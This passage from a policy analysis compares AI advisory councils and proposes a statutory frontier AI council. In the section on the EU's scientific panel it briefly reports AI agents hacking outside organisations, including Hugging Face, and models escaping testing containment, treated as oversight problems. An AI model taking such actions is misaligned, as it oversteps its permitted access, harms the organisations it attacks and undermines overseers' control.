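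Among the AI councils, NAIAC comes closest to the same experiment, because it advised two presidents under the same statute and with the same secretariat. Under Biden, it could point to eight loose or close matches. Under Trump, there is no good evidence that its report changed anything, and it stopped meeting. In Australia, the government chose 12 experts for a council and then dropped them as its policy on mandatory guardrails changed. In Britain, a former member of the data ethics board said that the government "weren't invested in what we were doing", according to Computer Weekly. The former member also said that the Office for AI, which supplied the AI Council's secretariat, was struggling to gain traction. By contrast, the new government commissioned Clifford's plan within days of the election.

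Whoever wants a council's advice must have the power to act on it. Tama points out in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion* that Bush appointed a commission to advance his goal of privatising Social Security, the state pension system, but failed because no Democrats would support it. The US security commission was better placed because the legislators who wanted its advice could put it into a bill.

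The best evidence against the rival explanation would be own-initiative advice that changed a policy the government was defending. None of the AI councils has a clear case. Four come part of the way:

- The US security commission wanted the head of the Pentagon's AI office to report higher up, and Congress imposed a version of this on the department. But Congress had asked for the commission's advice.
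- Clifford called for far more public computing power five months after Labour had shelved the Edinburgh supercomputer, and ministers later funded a new one. He was answering a government request, and researchers had protested too.
- Ireland's council proposed its observatory without any known government request. Ministers adopted the word and changed the purpose.
- Canada's council complained that binding rules would take too long, and officials then worked on a voluntary code. ChatGPT had created the same pressure.

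Britain's climate committee is stronger evidence that a council can change decisions, since its fourth carbon budget survived opposition from the Treasury. Parliament had created the committee when climate policy was popular, and the law still required ministers to respond to its advice when they found it inconvenient. A government may well fund a council because it wants the advice, but a later government can inherit the council and its powers even if it doesn't.

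Political demand therefore explains most of the large outcomes in the tables, such as Britain's acceptance of the action plan and Australia's retreat. The councils' design seems to have affected smaller things, including the details of a measure, how soon it came and whether outsiders could see what the government had refused. For example, the course for human resources staff that Congress enacted probably needed a commission with employees to draft it.

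### Influential advice is not always good advice

Uptake shows how much influence a council had, not whether its advice was good. Tama counted a commission as successful if the government adopted its main recommendations, at least in part, within two years, whether or not they did any good. He also asked members, staff and officials to score each commission's effect on policy from one to five. The commission on the 11 September attacks scored highest, at 4.61 against a median of 2.95. Congress had created the director of national intelligence that the commission wanted, but without meaningful powers over budgets and staff.

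Adopted advice may also have no practical effect. Gallagher said Congress had followed his commission's advice by requiring a national cyber exercise and a plan to keep the economy running after an attack. By 2023, neither had happened in any meaningful sense. Similarly, the human resources course counts as uptake even if the people who took it hire no better than before.

Governments can adopt advice because it is convenient. An adviser who recommends continuing an existing programme or studying a problem will usually score well in a count of adopted recommendations. NAIAC (2024) listed among its work a statement of "strong support" for Biden's executive order, which he could accept without changing anything. Ireland's government chose to measure how ready businesses were for AI, a safer subject than how many jobs AI might destroy. The council's original proposal may have been more valuable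 because the answer could have embarrassed ministers. The Hart-Rudman Commission had little influence in the eight months when its warning would have been most useful.

### Seats for industry

Industry has a large share of the seats on most of these bodies. Roughly 40 to 50 percent of the members of NAIAC, Ireland's council and Canada's task force came from companies or investment firms. Nearly all members of the US President's science council come from business. The main exception was Australia's expert group, which had nobody from a large technology company.

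In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) argue that officials rely on people who have developed or invested in AI because the technology changes so quickly. These people often have a direct interest in how governments regulate it. Public consultations draw a very different group. When the US government asked for comments on AI models whose internal parameters anyone can download, individuals sent 74 percent of the 326 responses and firms sent 9 percent. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI. Aaronson and Moreno also studied Colombia, and found that all three governments did little in response to the comments they received. Their study covers consultations, not councils, but it suggests that inviting comments does little to balance a council on which companies hold many seats.

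It is harder to show that industry members changed the advice. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the technology industry, called the security commission "extraordinarily conflicted" in an interview with Wired. One of its recommendations, which became law, was for the Pentagon to bring in more AI staff from technology companies through an exchange programme. The commission also recommended a Pentagon AI platform that would buy computing from approved cloud companies. Four commissioners worked for companies that sold such services. Newsio, repeating a CNBC investigation, said the commission's legislation "steered billions of dollars" of public money to industry. The provisions in the 2021 act that can be traced to the commission do not support so large a figure, though later laws may have added to the total.

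Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, replied that most of the 15 commissioners did not come from the technology industry. Members of Congress had nominated 12, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one. Ben Winters of EPIC supported some of the commission's proposed limits on government AI, but objected that it had not asked for a comprehensive privacy law or concrete rights for people harmed by AI. Omissions like these are probably the most important effect of industry membership and the hardest to prove, because a different commission might have made them too.

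The main argument for including industry members is that companies hold much of the expertise, since they build frontier AI and know about new capabilities months before anyone outside. Britain's AI Council had some industry members and still overlooked language models in its 2021 Roadmap, so a council with fewer might have done worse. Schmidt thought Washington was "typically behind in software". But knowing how a model works does not qualify someone to decide how strictly the state should regulate the company that sells it. An engineer from a frontier company can explain what a safety test would involve, but the engineer's employer has an obvious interest in who pays for it.

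Replacing the industry members might not have changed what governments did. Canada's government had chosen national champions as a theme before Patrick Pichette urged it to support Cohere. Australia's experts helped develop binding duties for companies, but a later minister dropped those duties. The choice of experts alone does not explain their advice, because the minister who chose them had also asked them to work on mandatory rules.

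## What design would give advice on frontier AI real influence

Most of the councils described so far advised on national strategies, where a delay of a few months did little harm. Advice on frontier AI goes out of date much sooner. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to Allwork.Space. At that rate, complexity grows roughly three to eight times in a year, so a council that meets annually would discuss quite different systems each time.

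Companies also hold most of the important facts, so an outside adviser may know little beyond what is public. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that developers often keep control of key information, and that tests before release do not always predict how a system will behave in use. The UN panel similarly found that safety tools often depend on the limited test data companies disclose, as Le Poidevin reported.

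The most capable model may also be one that its developer has not released. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if companies use AI to speed up their own AI research, governments may not recognise new threats, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, in time to act. An unreleased model can itself do harm. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether EU law covered models that escape from a testing environment.

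Finally, many of the experts have a financial stake in AI, as experts on the national councils did. Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reported similar concerns about the European Commission president's choice of envoy.

### The EU's scientific panel

An EU advisory body, the scientific panel of independent experts, can make a regulator consider acting against a particular AI model, a power that none of the national AI councils has. The regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

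The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's detailed rules. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts through an open call, for renewable two-year terms. It must try to include at least one national of each member state, and no more than three. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their other interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

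The Commission appointed all 60 panel members on 1 June 2026. Most are academics, according to the European Commission. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, and they include Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on Canada's National Council. Business and campaign groups have their own body, the Advisory Forum, so the panel does not have to represent them.

Members receive pay only for tasks that the AI Office requests and the Commission appoints them to carry out. They can start work on their own initiative, but without pay. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly supply the secretariat. Both arrangements give the AI Office some influence over how members spend their time.

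The panel can get information from companies only through the AI Office. The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel to ask for a company's documents. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task can see them.

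The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that members can issue one if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal test for "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. An alert needs a majority of the panel, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to demand information, evaluate the model, require the company to reduce the risk, or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the office has all the information it wants, and the panel's rules do not expressly require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

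There was no public sign by early December 2026 that the panel had issued an alert. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year from August 2025, before it gained full powers to investigate. But the panel had no members for the first ten months of that year.

The panel has already contributed to enforcement less formally. On 9 October, it held a special meeting about models escaping human control. More than ten weeks earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) had reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After the meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies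 about every case in which a model had breached containment and what they had changed as a result.

This is better evidence of a link between advice and a decision than most national councils can offer, because the Commission acknowledged the panel's contribution within weeks. But the Commission did not say which questions came from the panel, and the AI Office would very probably have questioned the companies anyway. The answers may also be hard to check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter whose signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

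### Shared evidence without recommendations

The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, gives governments evidence without telling them what to do. The countries at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit commissioned the series. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory panel, but the report's independent experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*).

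The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026. It favours some general practices, such as using several layers of safeguards, but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. This probably makes it easier for governments with different policies to support the same account of the facts. It also leaves ministers with no specific recommendations to accept or refuse, so nobody can calculate what share governments take up.

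There is little public evidence that national governments have used the International AI Safety Report. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it an evidence base for making "the right decisions", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The Australian Department of Industry's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the findings and names Australia's representative on the panel. Neither government identified a decision it had made because of the report. The report's influence may be mostly conceptual, which is difficult to trace.

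A yearly report is also slow for this subject. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that working groups report twice a year and publish extra reports on timely topics. A separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes, which would give the report political legitimacy without letting reviewers change the scientific findings.

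### The American testing centre

The United States has its own source of facts about frontier models, a testing centre in the Commerce Department that the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

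A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the agency would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Kratsios also co-chairs the President's science council, which is writing the report on AI risk for the Super Intelligence Force. If the plan goes ahead, he will oversee both the government's tests of frontier models and its outside advice on AI risk.

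Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. It needs the money, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but the centre's independence was already weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd asked for an explanation in a letter that month (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), and in August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, demanded the reasons for both actions.

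Publication stopped months before the planned move, so the move cannot have caused it. But the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre in about April, according to the report Reuters relayed. The sequence suggests that political control had been growing since the spring. It also shows why being close to a leader is risky for a body that supplies facts. When a president openly rejects advice, others can still argue with him, but if his staff control the test results, outsiders may not know that there is anything to dispute.

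### Nine clauses for a frontier AI council

A government that wanted strong independent advice on frontier AI could create a council by law on the following nine terms. None of the national AI councils has had all nine, so the combination is untested and the numbers are only reasonable starting points.

| Clause | Proposed terms |
|---|---|
| Statute | A permanent council whose chair can call meetings; the legislature reviews the law every five years |
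| Budget | A fixed sum for five years, which the sponsoring department cannot cut |
| Technical staff | About 20 people, mostly engineers and scientists, whom the council hires itself |
| Members | Twelve, six chosen by ministers and six by the legislature, for a single four-year term with pay for 40 days a year |
| Interests | No job, contract or shares with an AI developer; public declarations; recusal where another conflict arises |
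| Security clearance | At least five members and most staff; direct access to the state testing institute's results, including those on unreleased models |
| Publication | The council publishes its advice after 14 days; officials can redact only attack methods, trade secrets and personal data |
| Reply | The minister answers each recommendation within 60 days, with reasons for any refusal |
| Urgent warning | Any three cleared members can warn the responsible minister, who must answer within 72 hours |

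The statute would stop a minister from abolishing the council, and the chair's power to call meetings would stop the minister from leaving it idle, as happened to the US advisory committee. However, Scott Kupor, a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that rigid legislation could become obsolete at once. This is a good argument against putting technical thresholds in a law. The EU, for example, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a figure that could soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones. The argument is much weaker when the law only fixes who advises the government and when ministers must reply.

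A five-year budget would make it harder for a department to punish a council for unwelcome advice by cutting its funding. The objections are that the council would be expensive and that a new government with other priorities would have less flexibility. AI specialists are expensive, so a staff of 20 might cost £5 million to £10 million a year, plausibly more than the larger staff of Britain's climate committee. That is roughly the entire budget of the American testing centre. A government that spends so little on testing should expand it first, because a council needs reliable test results.

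Technical staff would check whether a test supports the conclusion officials or a company have drawn from it. But the council would compete with the testing institute for scarce specialists. The EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its new powers took effect, so losing even a few could matter. The council could reduce this competition by having its staff review the institute's data instead of running their own large experiments. It could also borrow some people from the institute for a year or two, though borrowing too many would make it dependent on the body it is checking.

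Paying members would buy more of their time. Twelve people working 40 days each would provide 480 days a year, about three times what Britain's AI Council had. The fee should be the same whether or not the government requested the work, since under the EU's method members aren't paid for advice they give on their own initiative. Members might still soften their advice to keep a paid post, which is why they should serve only a single term. But the US security commission had unpaid members and a full-time staff, and it achieved more than most councils, so if money were short, it would be better to cut members' pay than staff.

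The rules on interests would exclude some of the people who know frontier models best, but letting members with conflicts abstain instead would not work when most members have one. Companies' engineers could still give evidence and answer members' questions at hearings, and former employees could join the staff after selling their shares. The EU's 60 appointments suggest that enough independent experts exist, although a small country might have to recruit abroad.

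### Secrecy and democratic control

Security clearance is necessary because the most important results may concern unreleased models or methods of attack. Without it, a minister can always answer that the advisers would have advised differently if they had seen the secret evidence. But clearance gives the government a way to exclude critics, and members who have seen secret material may struggle to explain their advice in public. The council should therefore have some members without clearance, and anyone refused it should be able to appeal to a judge.

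Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects more broadly to the American system because it puts major judgments about AI inside a secretive intelligence agency. Outsiders cannot easily contest decisions when they cannot see the reasons for them. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration also declined in November 2026 to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

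Narrow redactions are meant to prevent this while keeping instructions for an attack secret. The European Commission can withhold the panel's opinions if they would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's "strategic interests". The last category could cover almost anything embarrassing. Under the proposed law, officials would have to justify each deletion, a judge would settle disputes, and the recommendation itself would always be public. The main risk is that companies would share less. A government that relies on voluntary access to models would need a legal power to demand information before it could safely promise this much openness.

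The duty to reply leaves the decision with an elected minister, who can refuse advice because it is too expensive, too cautious or against the government's programme. This is the best answer to the complaint that unelected experts would be making policy. Letting the legislature choose half the members also helps, though it could bring party politics into appointments. Officials could still write empty replies, so the council's staff would have to check the replies a year later, as the climate committee does.

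The clause allowing three members to issue an urgent warning is the most open to abuse, because those members could be mistaken or more alarmed than their colleagues. The EU requires a majority partly because an alert can have serious consequences for a company, but gathering 31 votes takes time. The proposed warning would only require the minister to answer, and the full council would vote within a week on whether to uphold it. Publishing how many warnings the council later withdrew would show whether members were using the power carelessly.

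### One warning, two routes

Suppose that on 1 March a state testing institute finds that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of water plants without expert help. The developer plans to release the model on 12 April. The table shows what would happen to the finding under a volunteer council that meets quarterly and last met on 17 February, and then under the proposed council.

| Date | Volunteer council | Proposed council |
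|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The institute tells its department; the members hear nothing | The institute tells its department and the council's staff |
| 4 March | No meeting | After staff check the results, three cleared members send an urgent warning |
| 7 March | No meeting | The minister replies, asking the developer to delay and the institute to repeat the test |
| 11 March | No meeting | The full council upholds the warning and recommends a delay until the developer fixes the problem |
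| 25 March | No meeting | The council publishes its recommendation without the method of attack |
| 12 April | The developer releases the model | The minister has had five weeks to act |
| 19 May | Members without clearance see a short summary and advise a delay | The minister's reasoned reply to the recommendation is already public |

The volunteer council's advice comes more than five weeks after the release. Its members could be excellent and still make no difference, because the department sets the calendar and controls the papers. If the developer has let people download the model, withdrawing it may be impossible.

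A sensible official would call the minister on 1 March without waiting for any council, so the proposed council adds little when the institute, the department and the minister all do their jobs. It matters more if the department withholds the result because the developer is an important investor, or if the minister's office prefers not to know. In those cases, the institute's legal duty to send its results to the council gives the warning a second route. Without that duty, the 72-hour deadline would be useless because the members would have no results to warn about.

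The minister could also read the warning and refuse to act. He might think the test was unrealistic, or that water companies could strengthen their defences before April. If the government had no power to block the release, he could only ask the developer to wait, and the developer could decline. The model would then come out on 12 April as planned, but the minister would have to publish his reasons by 10 May. If the second test showed the first was wrong, the council would have to withdraw its warning just as publicly.
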